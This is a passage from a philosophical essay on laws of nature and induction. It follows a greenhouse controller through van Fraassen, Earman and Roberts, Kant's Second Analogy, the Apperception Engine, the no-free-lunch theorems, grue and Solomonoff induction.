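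In van Fraassen's view, the main difficulty for Lewis is that how simple a theory looks depends on the language it is written in. With words like "grue", which means green if someone examines it before the year 2000 and blue otherwise, we can make a complicated theory look short and a simple one look long. Lewis therefore required the basic terms of a theory to stand for natural properties, which mark real distinctions between things. Van Fraassen points out that this reintroduces some metaphysics, although much less than Armstrong needs.

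Van Fraassen also thinks that Lewis's laws aren't necessary in the ordinary sense: "truth and simplicity just do not add up to necessity". He imagines a world that contains only golden spheres in stable orbits around one another, with small iron cubes lying on their surfaces. The best theories of that world would include that all golden things are spherical, which would make this a law and, by Lewis's definition, physically necessary. But there could surely have been a golden cube among the iron ones.

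This criticism is fair if a law has to compel its instances. A Humean can accept that Lewis's laws don't, since on the Humean view nothing does. But Lewis's account doesn't help with prediction either, because the best theories summarise all of history, including the future. If mercury stopped expanding tomorrow, the best theories would include the change, and "mercury always expands" would never have been a law. To believe today that it is a law, one must already have a view about what mercury will do tomorrow.

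### Could anyone have evidence of necessity?

Van Fraassen thinks that science can do without laws. He imagines a machine that takes its passengers to other possible worlds. One of these worlds has the same history as ours, past and future, but no laws. A released pencil still falls to the floor there. No experiment could tell the passengers which of the two worlds they were in, and he asks whether they would have any reason to go home.

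In *Contact with the Nomic*, Earman and Roberts (2005) turn this kind of case into an argument about evidence. Unlike van Fraassen, they believe that there are laws and that scientists discover them. Take any theory that includes a law, for example that mercury expands by law when warmed. A rival theory can be identical, including that mercury always expands when warmed, except that this is not a law. If laws are something beyond the observable facts, then for every world where the first theory is true, there is another where the rival is true and every observable fact is the same. No observation could then favour either theory over the other. They conclude that if laws were like this, nobody could have empirical grounds for believing that anything is a law. Since they think scientists do have such grounds, they infer that the laws can't vary independently of the observable facts.

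Earman and Roberts use an example from physics to answer the obvious objection that the rival theory makes the expansion of mercury a cosmic coincidence. Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism has four equations. Two describe how the fields change over time, and the other two constrain the fields at each moment. If the constraints hold at any one time, the equations of change guarantee that they hold at all times. So one theory can treat all four equations as laws, while another treats only the equations of change as laws and the constraints as facts about the fields at some earlier time. In the second theory, the constraints always hold without being laws, and this is no coincidence because the equations of change maintain them.

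This example doesn't cover the case in which nothing is a law. For that case, Earman and Roberts rely on a more general argument. Every observation is equally probable under both theories, so a preference for one can come only from a prior. No method of choosing between the theories could be reliable, since it would give the same answer in both of the twin worlds and be wrong in one. That includes choosing the lawful theory as the better explanation, as a defender of necessity might, on the grounds that better explanations are more likely to be true. Natural selection and scientific training couldn't have taught people to choose correctly either, because someone who picked the wrong theory would build the same thermometers, have the same number of children and be just as successful as a scientist.

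Earman and Roberts think this argument does not rule out induction, even though no present evidence settles whether mercury will expand tomorrow. They distinguish the two cases by the kind of risk involved. A prediction that mercury will expand tomorrow can turn out to be wrong, and they think the norms of science permit that risk. Someone who already accepts that mercury always expands, and adds that it does so by necessity, takes on a further belief that no observation could show to be false. They think the norms of science give no support to taking that kind of risk.

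A necessitarian can resist this conclusion by holding that some beliefs about laws are justified on non-empirical grounds. Earman and Roberts also admit that their conclusion partly expresses a view about what is valuable in science. But the dispute hardly matters to an agent that learns from sensors. Every reading it will ever receive is the same under both theories, so it should make the same predictions and take the same actions whichever one it accepts. Whether a regularity is permanent or will expire does make a difference to what will happen, but necessity turned out not to help the agent decide between those possibilities.

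### The mercury in the tube

Suppose, finally, that the necessitarians are right. Mercury expands by necessity when heated, the necessity never lapses, and the greenhouse controller knows this for certain. The builder replaces the second probe with a mercury thermometer and a small camera that reads the height of the column.

If a glass thermometer cracks and loses a thousandth of its mercury, it will read about six degrees low, because one degree of warming raises the column only as much as adding about one part in 6,300 of the mercury would. The readings are wrong even though the remaining mercury still follows the law of thermal expansion without exception.

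To infer the air temperature from the height of the column, the controller has to rely on a general claim, that mercury expands by a fixed amount for each degree, and a particular one, that this tube is intact, still has its original scale and is as warm as the air around the plants. Suppose the controller gives the general claim a probability of 0.999 and the particular one 0.95, and treats them as independent. The probability that both are true is then 0.949. Proving that the general claim holds of necessity would raise this only to 0.95, because nearly all the doubt concerns the tube.

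Essences of the kind Ellis proposes wouldn't reduce that doubt. It may be in mercury's nature to expand when heated, but nothing in the greenhouse has a nature that makes it an accurate thermometer. The glass, the mercury and the camera would all still behave according to their natures even if the tube were cracked.

The ice test would expose the leak, because the thermometer would read about −6 °C. The test works only if ice melts at the same temperature this week as last week and mercury keeps expanding at the same rate. It works just as well if these regularities could have been otherwise.

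## Must an agent assume laws before its inputs can be about a world?

The question so far has been whether the controller should believe its readings or predict from them, which assumes that the readings are about something. Immanuel Kant questioned that assumption in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised in 1787). He argued that without necessary rules a mind would have only a stream of impressions, which wouldn't be about objects or events and so couldn't be right or wrong about them. Hume assumed that we experience flames and heat, and asked what entitles us to connect them. If Kant is right, nobody can experience an event without already relying on such connections.

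Philosophers call this a transcendental argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments*, such an argument usually starts from something a sceptic accepts, for example that we have experiences. The next premise is that something the sceptic doubts is necessary for having them, and the conclusion is that the doubted thing must be the case. If such an argument worked for laws, the controller wouldn't have to infer them from its log, because its log couldn't be about anything without them.

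### A house and a ship

Kant gives the argument in the Second Analogy. He begins by noting that we perceive things one after another, whether or not they happen in that order. If you stand close to a large house, you see the roof, then the walls, then the ground floor. If you watch a ship drift downstream, you see it higher up the river and then lower down. Your perceptions form a sequence in both cases, but the parts of the house exist at the same time, while the ship's positions follow one another.

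For Kant, the difference is whether the perceptions could have come in a different order. You could have started with the ground floor of the house, but you couldn't have seen the ship downstream first. Cao's *A Defense of the Second Analogy* uses P. F. Strawson's term "order-indifference" for the property that perceptions of the house have and perceptions of an event lack.

The greenhouse controller would face the same problem if a motor carried its probe between the roof and the floor. Suppose the probe records 28 °C, then 19 °C. Either the roof is at 28 °C and the floor at 19 °C, or the air has cooled by nine degrees. Time stamps don't settle this, because they give only the order of the readings. The controller needs rules to decide, such as that moving the probe doesn't cool the air and opening the vents does, and without any such rule the readings represent neither a difference between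 places nor a change over time.

Hutton (2021), in *Kant, Causation and Laws of Nature*, summarises the argument in four steps:

1. I can represent an event only if something makes the order of my perceptions non-arbitrary.
2. Only the concept of a cause can do this, so I have to presuppose that the event has a cause.
3. Therefore I have to represent every event as caused.
4. Therefore every event in the realm of appearances has a cause.

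The realm of appearances is the world as we can experience it, which Kant distinguished from things as they are in themselves.

Scholars disagree about how much Kant meant to prove. He may have meant only that every event has some cause, or that every event follows from its cause by a universal and necessary law. Hutton thinks Kant saw no difference between these claims, because Kant's concept of a cause already includes a law. Kant does write that an earlier state must contain a condition from which the event "always and necessarily follows". On Béatrice Longuenesse's less demanding reading, someone who sees an event has to be committed to looking for a causal rule, but needn't have found one. This seems more plausible, since people can see a ship do something they can't yet explain.

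### Kant's conditions as a computer program

Richard Evans, a computer scientist at DeepMind (not the Evans who wrote with Thébault), turned Kant's account into a program. Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019), in *Making sense of sensory input*, call it the Apperception Engine. Its input is a sensory sequence, which is a list of moments with whatever readings arrived at each one. Some readings may be missing. Its output is a theory with four parts:

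- a list of objects, with the properties and relations they can have
- the facts that hold at the first moment
- rules, some of which connect facts at the same moment, while others give the facts at the next moment
- constraints, which say which properties exclude one another

Running the rules from the initial facts generates a complete history. A fact persists until the rules produce another that excludes it. The theory explains the sequence of readings if this history contains each one at the right moment. Rules apply to all objects of a given type at all times, and can't name a particular object.

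Evans and colleagues think a theory makes sense of the readings only if it explains them and also meets four unity conditions. Spatial unity requires a chain of relations between any two objects at every moment. Conceptual unity requires every property and relation to belong to some constraint. Static unity requires the facts at each moment to satisfy all the constraints and same-moment rules. Temporal unity, which corresponds to the Second Analogy, requires causal rules to connect each moment to the next. Every theory in this format meets the temporal condition automatically, because its rules generate the history.

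### Two sensors and three worlds

In the paper's main example, two sensors, A and B, can each be on or off. A question mark stands for a missing reading.

| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ? | off | on | on | ? | on | on | off | on | ? |
| B | ? | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | ? | ? |

One theory adds an unobserved third sensor, C. The three form a ring in which A copies C's previous value, B copies A's, and C copies B's. If A and B start on and C starts off, the history runs as follows.

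| Moment | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

Moment 4 repeats moment 1, so the cycle continues forever. The cycle matches every reading and supplies the missing ones, with A off at moment 5, B off at moment 9, and both on at moment 10.

In another theory, which has no hidden sensor, each of the two sensors passes through three internal states, two of which turn it on. The sensors start in different states. In a third theory, the sensors move around three cells, two black and one white, and each is on whenever it is over a black cell. Their internal states don't change.

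All three theories meet the unity conditions and imply exactly the same readings. The engine selects the theory with the lowest total of initial facts and terms in the rules. The ring needs six initial facts and two rules of three terms each, for a total of 12. The theory with internal states totals 16 and the one with moving sensors 17, so the engine selects the ring. As with the hidden heater, this choice comes from a prior, here one in favour of short theories, and not from a reading from sensor C.

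The engine searches for theories one template at a time. Each template limits the number of objects, properties and rules in a theory, and the length of each rule. For each template, a logic solver returns the simplest theory that covers the readings and meets the unity conditions, if one exists. The engine stores that theory and tries more templates until time runs out, because a larger template sometimes allows a simpler theory. In this example, it first found a version of the theory with internal states, and found the ring later, when a template allowed an extra object.

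The user also has to tell the engine that on and off exclude each other. Otherwise it could explain a flashing light by positing a sensor that is always both on and off, since those states would include every reading.

### Deciding that a reading is wrong

The basic engine assumes that every reading is correct. In one example, a sensor reports *p* nineteen times and *q* once, at the third moment. The engine accounts for the *q* with three hidden states that count the moments until it arrives, which gives the theory a score of 10, where lower is better. A more tolerant version can treat a reading as a mistake and add a penalty for it. If the penalty is 1, the theory that the sensor's state is always *p* scores 2, one for its initial fact and one for the mistake.

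Kant also thought that rules were needed to distinguish events from imagination. He wrote that if an apparent event didn't follow necessarily from what came before, he would have to treat it as "only a subjective play of my imaginings". An agent can't call a reading mistaken without some expectation of what the reading should have been.

On ten simple sequences, the tolerant engine needed 30 readings to reach perfect accuracy, while the basic one needed 10. But the tolerant engine was still 88 per cent accurate when 30 per cent of the readings were false, whereas the basic one did no better than guessing once there were any errors. Those errors were random, but if a heater warmed the probe on a timer, a rule for the readings would be simpler than a long list of mistakes, and the engine would include the heater's schedule in its model of the world.

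### How well the engine did

In 2019, Evans and colleagues tested the basic engine on five kinds of task, with a four-hour limit on an ordinary desktop computer. They counted a task as solved only if the engine got every hidden reading right.

| Task | Solved |
|---|---|
| Predict a ring of 11 cells that switch on and off by fixed rules | 249 of 256 |
| Continue a drum rhythm or nursery tune | 22 of 30 |
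| Continue a letter sequence from an intelligence test | 23 of 30 |
| Combine light and touch sensors on the same cells | 17 of 20 |
| Locate moving objects while others hide them | 18 of 20 |

In the ring tasks, the engine had no information about which cells were neighbours and had to infer an arrangement from the readings. This supports the claim that an agent can construct a spatial order instead of receiving one.

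Evans and colleagues compared the engine with two simple rules, one that always predicted the same value and one that always predicted no change, and with two small neural networks. The engine did much better than all four. Each network had to learn from a single record of under 300 bits, so the comparison shows how much built-in structure helps when data are scarce, but not how well current AI systems, which have already learned a great deal from earlier training, would do. A rival program that also learns logical rules solved some simple tasks but ran out of memory on the rings, tunes and letters.

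The later thesis *Kant's Cognitive Architecture* (Evans, 2020) extended the engine to raw inputs such as images and tested it on a version of Kant's house example. The engine received input from a sixteen-pixel picture through a movable window that showed four pixels at a time, along with the commands that moved the window. It correctly treated the changing readings as views of an unchanging picture. However, it reconstructed the picture upside down and interpreted "up" as down and "down" as up. Its interpretation still fitted every reading because the two errors cancelled out.

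### Did Kant confuse two kinds of necessity?

Strawson charged in 1966 that the Second Analogy rests on "a non sequitur of numbing grossness", and Arthur Lovejoy had made a similar complaint in 1906. Suppose a coin lands heads and then, on the next toss, tails. Compare two claims about it:

- If heads came before tails, and you saw each result as it happened, you must have seen heads first.
- If heads came up, tails had to come up next.

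The first claim is true because of what it means to see things as they happen. The second is about how one toss affects the next, and it is false of a fair coin. Strawson thought Kant argued for something like the first claim but concluded something like the second. If the ship moved downstream, we must see its positions in that order, but it doesn't follow that the ship had to move downstream.

In *Causality and Community*, Langton suggests the reply that Strawson gives too little weight to Kant's idealism. Strawson's objection starts with a coin whose results already have an order, and uses that order to explain the order of the perceptions. Kant was asking how a perceiver comes to represent results as having an order. If there is no ready-made sequence of events to compare perceptions with, a rule has to supply the order, and the events as we represent them will have whatever necessity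 the rule has.

This answers part of the objection, but it doesn't show that the rule must make tails follow heads. An observer can work out the order of the results from rules about hands, tables and light, and the fact that a coin stays as it is until something moves it. None of these rules determines which face comes up.

The rules may not have to be universal either. Hutton, arguing against Longuenesse's attempt to find a separate argument for universal laws in the Second Analogy, points out that causal rules would give each event a definite place in time even if they were less than universal. He avoids the difficulty by holding that lawfulness is part of Kant's concept of a cause. But then the second step has to show that ordering our perceptions requires a concept that strong, and it is hard to see why a rule that held only in this river and only this year wouldn't be enough.

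### What we must believe and what is true

The philosopher Barry Stroud raised a more general objection in 1968. Even if we couldn't have experience without believing in laws, a sceptic can answer that the belief is enough, and that it doesn't follow that there are any laws. Stroud thought that getting from the belief to the laws would require something like the verification principle, which says that a claim has no meaning unless we could find out whether it is true. Anyone who accepts that principle can dismiss the sceptic without a transcendental argument.

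The Apperception Engine illustrates Stroud's point. Evans and colleagues prove that every sensory sequence has some theory that meets all the unity conditions. Their proof constructs one by giving the sensor a new hidden state at each moment. For the sequence on, off, on, off, on, off, on, the theory has seven states. One rule leads from each state to the next, and another sets the sensor on or off in each state. The theory is a list of the readings written as laws. It has no rule for leaving the seventh state, so it predicts that the sensor will stay on forever.

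The engine could use the same construction to find a lawful theory for any sequence of coin tosses, so finding one is no evidence that anything lawful produced the record. A short theory of a long record is better evidence, because very few of the possible sequences of a thousand tosses have one. But that is ordinary evidence about the observed cases, and using it to predict the next case raises Hume's question again.

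A theory can also be short and unified but wrong. In all seven failures on the ring tasks and three of the seven failures on the letter sequences, the engine found a theory that covered the readings and met the unity conditions, but its prediction was wrong.

Kant addressed the gap between belief and truth by limiting his claim about laws to the realm of appearances, which he thought the rules of our understanding help to shape. But the heater beside the probes belongs to that realm as much as the plants do, and someone who walks into the greenhouse can see it. So even if Kant's argument is sound, ordinary tests are still needed to find out whether these probes are accurate.

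A more modest conclusion survives Stroud's objection. An agent that treats "28, then 19" as evidence that the air cooled is already relying on rules about its probe and the air, so it can't consistently accept that evidence while suspending judgement about every regularity. This means it can't first justify trust in its inputs and only then ask whether to generalise from them. It has a reason to trust both its inputs and some regularities, or neither.

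### Are the rules in a model laws of nature?

Even if an agent must have some rules, that doesn't make any particular rule necessary, so these rules aren't what necessitarians such as Armstrong were looking for. A club's constitution may require a treasurer without requiring any particular member to be treasurer. Similarly, the engine has to find some set of rules, but in the example with two sensors it could have used any of three sets. Evans himself stresses that, on his reading of Kant, an agent may construct any rules it likes as long as they satisfy the unity conditions.

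The engine's rules also don't make anything happen outside the computer. A necessary law of the kind Armstrong wanted would force the sensors to switch. The rule that A copies C only generates values in the engine's own history, and if A did something else tomorrow, the engine would need a new rule. Every rule in a theory applies at all times, even the rules that count up to a single odd reading. A theory made entirely of permanent rules could therefore describe a regularity that stopped after a thousand days, though the theory would be longer.

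A Humean can accept all of this. The engine selects the shortest theory that covers the readings, which resembles Lewis's account of laws as the best summary of what happens, except that the engine summarises a log of readings instead of the whole history of the world.

Evans and colleagues have evidence that structure matters, because they tested the engine with parts removed. Without conceptual unity, it solved only 5 per cent of the ring tasks, 7 per cent of the letter sequences and none of the tunes. *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (2020) reports that performance fell noticeably when each of the four conditions was turned off. The figures from 2019 are less impressive because they cover the removal of only two conditions, and without spatial unity the engine failed just four more of the 256 ring tasks, one more letter sequence and no more tunes. Conceptual unity matters so much partly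 because facts in the program persist until something excludes them, so without exclusions nothing ever stops being true.

These tests show which assumptions help this program predict, not whether the assumptions are true or whether an agent is justified in making them. Other learners build in different assumptions. The tests also used worlds that suited the engine. The rings, for example, followed fixed rules that Evans and colleagues had chosen. Given a record of coin tosses, the basic engine would have been led by the same assumptions to construct elaborate laws that predicted no better than chance.

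## How much must a learner assume before it sees any data?

Evans and colleagues built their engine to look for lawful theories and to prefer short ones, and it did far worse when they removed some of that structure. A very simple learning task shows why nobody can build a learner that assumes nothing and lets the data decide.

### After three 1s

Suppose a learner has seen the digits 1, 1, 1 and has to give a probability that the next digit is 1. Only two four-digit sequences of 0s and 1s fit what it has seen, 1110 and 1111. If the learner treats all sequences of the same length as equally likely, the probability is 1/2. For the same reason, it would still be 1/2 after a million 1s.

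The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace assumed instead that the source produces 1s in some fixed proportion, and that every proportion between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. The probability of *n* 1s in a row is then 1/(*n* + 1), which is 1/4 for three and 1/5 for four. So after three 1s, the probability of a fourth is 1/5 ÷ 1/4, or 4/5. After *n* 1s, the probability of another is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is Laplace's rule, which he applied to the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

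Costa (2025) points out in *From Hume to Jaynes* that this prior lets a learner predict the next case but never confirm a law. After a thousand 1s, the probability that the next thousand digits are all 1s is 1,001/2,001, or about one half, but the probability that every later digit is a 1 is zero. This is because "always 1" requires the proportion of 1s to be exactly 1, and Laplace's prior gives zero probability to any single proportion. In 1939 the British scientist Harold Jeffreys proposed giving half of the prior probability to "always 1" and spreading the other half evenly over all proportions. With that prior, the probability of "always 1" is 4/5 after three 1s.

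The table compares these priors with one on which the digits come from a bag of eight balls, drawn without replacement.

| What the learner assumes beforehand | Probability that the next digit is 1, after 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|
| All sequences are equally likely | 0.50 |
| All proportions of 1s are equally likely (Laplace) | 0.80 |
| "Always 1" has probability 0.5, the rest as Laplace (Jeffreys) | 0.96 |
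| The bag held four 1s and four 0s | 0.20 |

All four learners have the same data, and none has made an arithmetic mistake. Costa objects that Jeffreys's choice of one half is arbitrary and that no data could supply it. Following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, he holds that induction only requires keeping one's beliefs consistent with one another as evidence comes in. But all four learners do that. Consistency governs how each moves from its prior to its prediction, and it gives an engineer no reason to choose one prior over another.

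A prior that treats all sequences as equally likely makes a strong assumption, because it amounts to certainty that a fair coin produces the digits. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, note that George Boole had seen this problem by 1854. They also quote the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought this prior amounted to a principle "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations of the future". Gerhard Schurz adds that someone who holds it is certain in advance that half of the digits will be 1s in the long run and that no computer program could generate the sequence.

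### The no-free-lunch theorems

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved results about machine learning that many people read as a mathematical version of Hume's argument. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain them with a bowl of oatmeal. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only the results from earlier mornings. There are eight possible histories. A learning algorithm assigns a fixed guess to each possible past, and since there are seven possible pasts (including the empty one on the first morning), there are 2⁷ = 128 algorithms.

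Each of the 128 algorithms makes no mistakes in exactly one of the eight possible histories, one mistake in three of them, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one. Any guess about a morning's oatmeal can turn out right or wrong, so each history produces a different one of the eight possible patterns of hits and misses. All the algorithms therefore have the same average score, whether they predict that past mornings will repeat, predict the opposite, or always guess "tasty".

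The same thing happens in classification. Suppose a bowl can be hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl, and someone has tasted six of them. If there are only two possible tastes, there are four ways the other two kinds could taste. Any algorithm predicts both correctly in one of these cases, only one correctly in two, and neither correctly in one.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. He applied this to cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing between methods by testing each on data it wasn't trained on. In his view, choosing the method that did worst in the test would work just as well on average.

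The average in these theorems gives every possible history the same weight, so Wolpert's conclusion depends on the prior that made a million 1s worthless as evidence. Rao and colleagues objected in 1995 that learning is impossible by definition in such a universe, so it is hardly surprising that all learners do equally badly there. Wolpert replied that anyone who thinks the real world is different must show that it differs in a way that suits their algorithm, and that as many priors favour one algorithm as favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this only counts priors equally instead of histories, and that Wolpert must justify equal weights in either case. That seems right, because he presented his result as showing what follows when one makes no assumptions, and equal weights are an assumption.

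A weaker result holds without equal weights. Any algorithm that takes only data as input does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well, so no such algorithm is the best choice in every situation.

### Justified relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the weaker result but deny that it leaves standard algorithms without a justification. They argue that most of these algorithms take both data and a model, meaning a set of hypotheses or a prior that the user supplies. One can prove that such an algorithm does well relative to whichever model it receives, but it makes no sense to ask whether it works in every world.

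Suppose the greenhouse controller has to predict each morning whether the afternoon will be hotter than 30 °C. Its builder gives it 100 rules of the form "yes, if the nine o'clock reading is above *x*", each with a different *x*, and tells it to adopt the rule that would have made the fewest mistakes so far. A standard calculation shows that about 1,660 days of data are enough to make it 95 per cent likely that the chosen rule's true error rate is within ten percentage points of the best of the 100. Choosing the rule with the most mistakes has no such guarantee, so the two procedures aren't equally justified.

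With a million rules instead of 100, the same guarantee takes about 3,500 days. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, draws an argument for simplicity from the fact that a simpler set of hypotheses comes with a better guarantee. But the guarantee only concerns how close the learner gets to the best rule in the set, so if all 100 rules are poor, the learner will still choose a poor one. The builder must therefore balance the advantage of a small set against what she already knows about which rules might work.

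These guarantees also depend on a form of the assumption Hume questioned, that the future will resemble the past. Every case, past or future, must be an independent draw from one unchanging distribution, though the learner doesn't need to know what that distribution is. Greenhouse data don't meet this condition, because July's weather comes from a different distribution than February's and one hot day makes another more likely. The builder can use the mathematics to work out what follows if the future resembles the past in this exact sense, but not to show that it will.

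### Grue

Telling the learner to continue whatever pattern it has found doesn't supply the missing assumption, because the same data can fit more than one pattern. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this in the 1950s with "grue" (green if examined before a certain date, blue otherwise), the word that van Fraassen used against Lewis. Every emerald examined before that date has been both green and grue, so a learner that continues the pattern could expect either green or blue emeralds afterward, depending on which pattern it picks.

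The same argument applies to a thermometer. If the installer made his forty comparisons in spring, they fit "this probe is accurate" and "this probe is accurate until the end of July and reads three degrees high from then on" equally well. No comparison made before August could distinguish between these hypotheses.

Most people reply that "grue" is an artificial word because its definition mentions a date. Goodman answered that this depends on which words one starts with. The word "bleen" applies to things examined before the date and found blue, and to other things if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise, so her definition of "green" would mention a date.

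A better reply is that a simple device can sort green things from blue ones without a clock, while a grue detector needs one. This is a real difference, and it makes green easier to detect, but it doesn't show that green is the pattern that will last, and a controller with a clock can track either. Goodman proposed that we should extend the patterns whose words people have often used for successful predictions. This describes our habits well, but as a justification it relies on one more record of past success, and people who speak of grue would have an equally good record up to the date in grue's definition.

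Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that even someone with a guarantee that induction is justified would still not know how to do it. The builder of a learning system decides how it will do induction when she chooses which quantities it will work with.

### Solomonoff's universal prior

If every prior favours some patterns, the natural remedy is a prior that includes all of them. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published an ambitious attempt at this in 1964. His prior is based on a computer running a program whose bits are chosen by coin tosses. A given program of *n* bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves its chance. The prior probability of a string of digits is the probability that the computer's output begins with that string. As digits arrive, the learner discards the programs whose output doesn't match and predicts with the rest, weighting each by its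 probability.

In a toy version, only three programs fit 1, 1, 1. "Print 1 for ever" takes 10 bits, "print 1, 1, 1 and then 0 for ever" takes 13, and "repeat 1, 1, 1, 0" takes 14. Multiplied by 2¹⁴ to make them easier to read, their weights are 16, 2 and 1. The probability that the next digit is 1 is therefore 16/19, or about 0.84.

In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) see this as reconciling two old pieces of advice. Epicurus recommended keeping every theory that fits the observations, and William of Ockham recommended the simplest one. Solomonoff's learner keeps all the theories that fit but gives the simple ones more weight. Rathmanner and Hutter think this arguably solves the problem of formalising the best possible inductive inference.

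Their confidence rests largely on a theorem. Suppose that some process produces the digits, possibly with an element of chance, and that a computer could calculate its probabilities. Let *K* be the length in bits of the shortest program that does so. At each step, take the difference between the probability that Solomonoff's learner gives to a 1 and the true probability, and square it. Add up these squares over the whole sequence, however long it is, and take the average over the sequences the process might produce. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the result:

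total expected squared error < ½ × ln 2 × *K* ≈ 0.347 × *K*

If the shortest program for a process is 1,000 bits long, the total is at most about 347. In the fuller statement of his theorem, Hutter adds a constant that depends on the choice of computer but not on the length of the sequence.

In outline, the proof relies on the true process being one of the hypotheses in the mixture, with a share of about 2⁻ᴷ. The mixture therefore always gives the actual digits at least 2⁻ᴷ times the probability that the true process gives them. Whenever the learner predicts worse than the true process, the ratio of these two probabilities falls, but it can fall by at most *K* halvings in total. The ½ and the ln 2 come from converting these halvings into squared errors.

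This is the strongest result about induction without a fixed model, but it may be less reassuring than it sounds. A total squared error of 347 allows about 34,700 predictions that are each wrong by 0.1. If the controller predicted one digit every ten minutes, that would be about 240 days' worth of predictions, and the builder couldn't tell from the theorem when those errors would occur.

### What the theorem assumes

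Solomonoff's prior includes every process that a computer could calculate. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, still counts the restriction to computable processes as an inductive assumption, even though it leaves a very wide range. Prediction programs can only use computable methods, but nobody has shown that nature is restricted in the same way.

The prior also depends on the choice of programming language, which raises Goodman's problem again, with programming languages in place of English words. The same program can have different lengths on different computers. In the toy example, a computer with a special 5-bit instruction for "1, 1, 1 and then 0 for ever" would give that program a weight of 512 instead of 2, and the probability that the next digit is 1 would fall from 0.84 to 0.03.

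Defenders answer with the invariance theorem. Any universal computer can imitate any other if it first receives a translation program, so changing computers changes *K* by at most the length of that program, a fixed constant that doesn't matter in the long run. But the constant can be arbitrarily large. If the translation program takes 10,000 bits, it could add nearly 3,500 to the bound on the total error, and an agent that has to act this week may not get enough data for that to stop mattering. Sterkenburg points out that for any particular string, the ratio between the probabilities that two such priors give it can be anything.

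He also doubts the claim, common among Solomonoff's followers, that the theorem supports Ockham's razor. The learner converges because its prior gives every computable process a positive share. It would still converge even if the shares followed no recognisable idea of simplicity, as long as none was zero. The bound would then depend on the true process's share.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Hilary Putnam raised a more serious objection in 1963, against Carnap's attempt to write down a logic of induction. Putnam thought a universal method should eventually detect any pattern a computer could generate. He also thought a computer should be able to carry out the method, since otherwise it would hardly be a method. He proved that no method can satisfy both requirements.

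Sterkenburg gives a simple version of the proof. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a digit to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. A computer can follow this procedure, so the sequence has a computable pattern, and the predictor never learns it.

Applied to Laplace's rule, the recipe produces a simple alternating sequence. The rule begins by giving 1 a probability of 1/2, and if ties always go to 1, the first digit is 1. The rule then gives another 1 a probability of 2/3, so the recipe makes the next digit 0. This returns the probability to 1/2, and the sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. The pattern is obvious after a few digits, but Laplace's rule cannot detect it because it uses only the number of 1s and 0s so far, not their order.

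This argument does not apply to Solomonoff's learner, because no computer can carry out its calculations. Its defenders usually reply that it is an ideal that real systems can approximate, for example by running only programs below a certain length for a limited time. But any approximation that runs on a computer is a computable predictor, so Putnam's recipe produces a pattern that it will never learn. The advice to approximate Solomonoff's learner also rules out no prediction method, because, according to Sterkenburg, one can choose the computer and the limits so that any method counts as an approximation to some version of it.

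Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that the usual replies to the objections about language and computability conflict. Defenders reply to the first objection that priors based on different programming languages agree in the long run, and to the second that a prior no computer can calculate can still be approximated. But the approximations don't share the long-run behaviour of the original priors, so defenders can't rely on both replies.

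A neural network trained on sequences from many different sources can learn to predict roughly as a mixture of those sources would. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, prove that if the network's predictions are close to the mixture's overall, its extra error is small on average over the sources. For a single source with a prior share *w*, however, the extra error can be of the order of η/*w*, where η is the network's overall shortfall in bits. If η is 0.01 and the source's share is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, the extra error can be in the thousands. The exact mixture's total error for that source is at most about 14. This measure counts both digits, so it gives double Hutter's figure.

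The construction behind this result is a network that predicts perfectly except after one very unusual opening, when it guesses at random for a long time. Since that opening almost never occurs in training, the fault barely raises the network's average error. But in a world that does begin that way, the network fails every time. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why large language models can do very well on broad tests and badly in rare situations.

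### An error bound on the input string

Even the exact theorem covers only how well the learner predicts the digits that arrive. In the greenhouse with the hidden heater, Solomonoff's learner would learn to predict them very well, because a short program can describe a heater on a timer. Its total error would stay below the bound, but the vents would still open while the plants were cold.

An essay in the journal Glass Bead identifies, as a separate part of Hume's problem, the assumption that memory preserves past observations accurately. A learner that relies on the theorem also makes this assumption, because the theorem takes the stored string as given.

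### Is a very small prior enough?

Solomonoff gives every computable pattern some weight. Yudkowsky claims that a learner doesn't need a full theory of which patterns deserve more weight. He thinks induction only requires that the learner not start by giving an absurdly small probability to the world being orderly.

A learner doesn't have to begin with any confidence that nature is uniform. Suppose it is nearly certain that its digits come from a fair coin, and gives a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰, to "the digits are always 1". Each 1 is certain under the second hypothesis and has a probability of one half under the first, so each 1 that arrives doubles the odds in favour of the second. After 100 such digits the odds are even, and after 120 they are 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. If a digit arrives every ten minutes, this takes less than a day.

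No amount of data can raise a prior of zero, and a prior of 2 to the power of minus a billion would take a billion digits of data to overcome. But few people would defend priors that low, and Yudkowsky is right that the assumption he asks for is much weaker than "the future will resemble the past".

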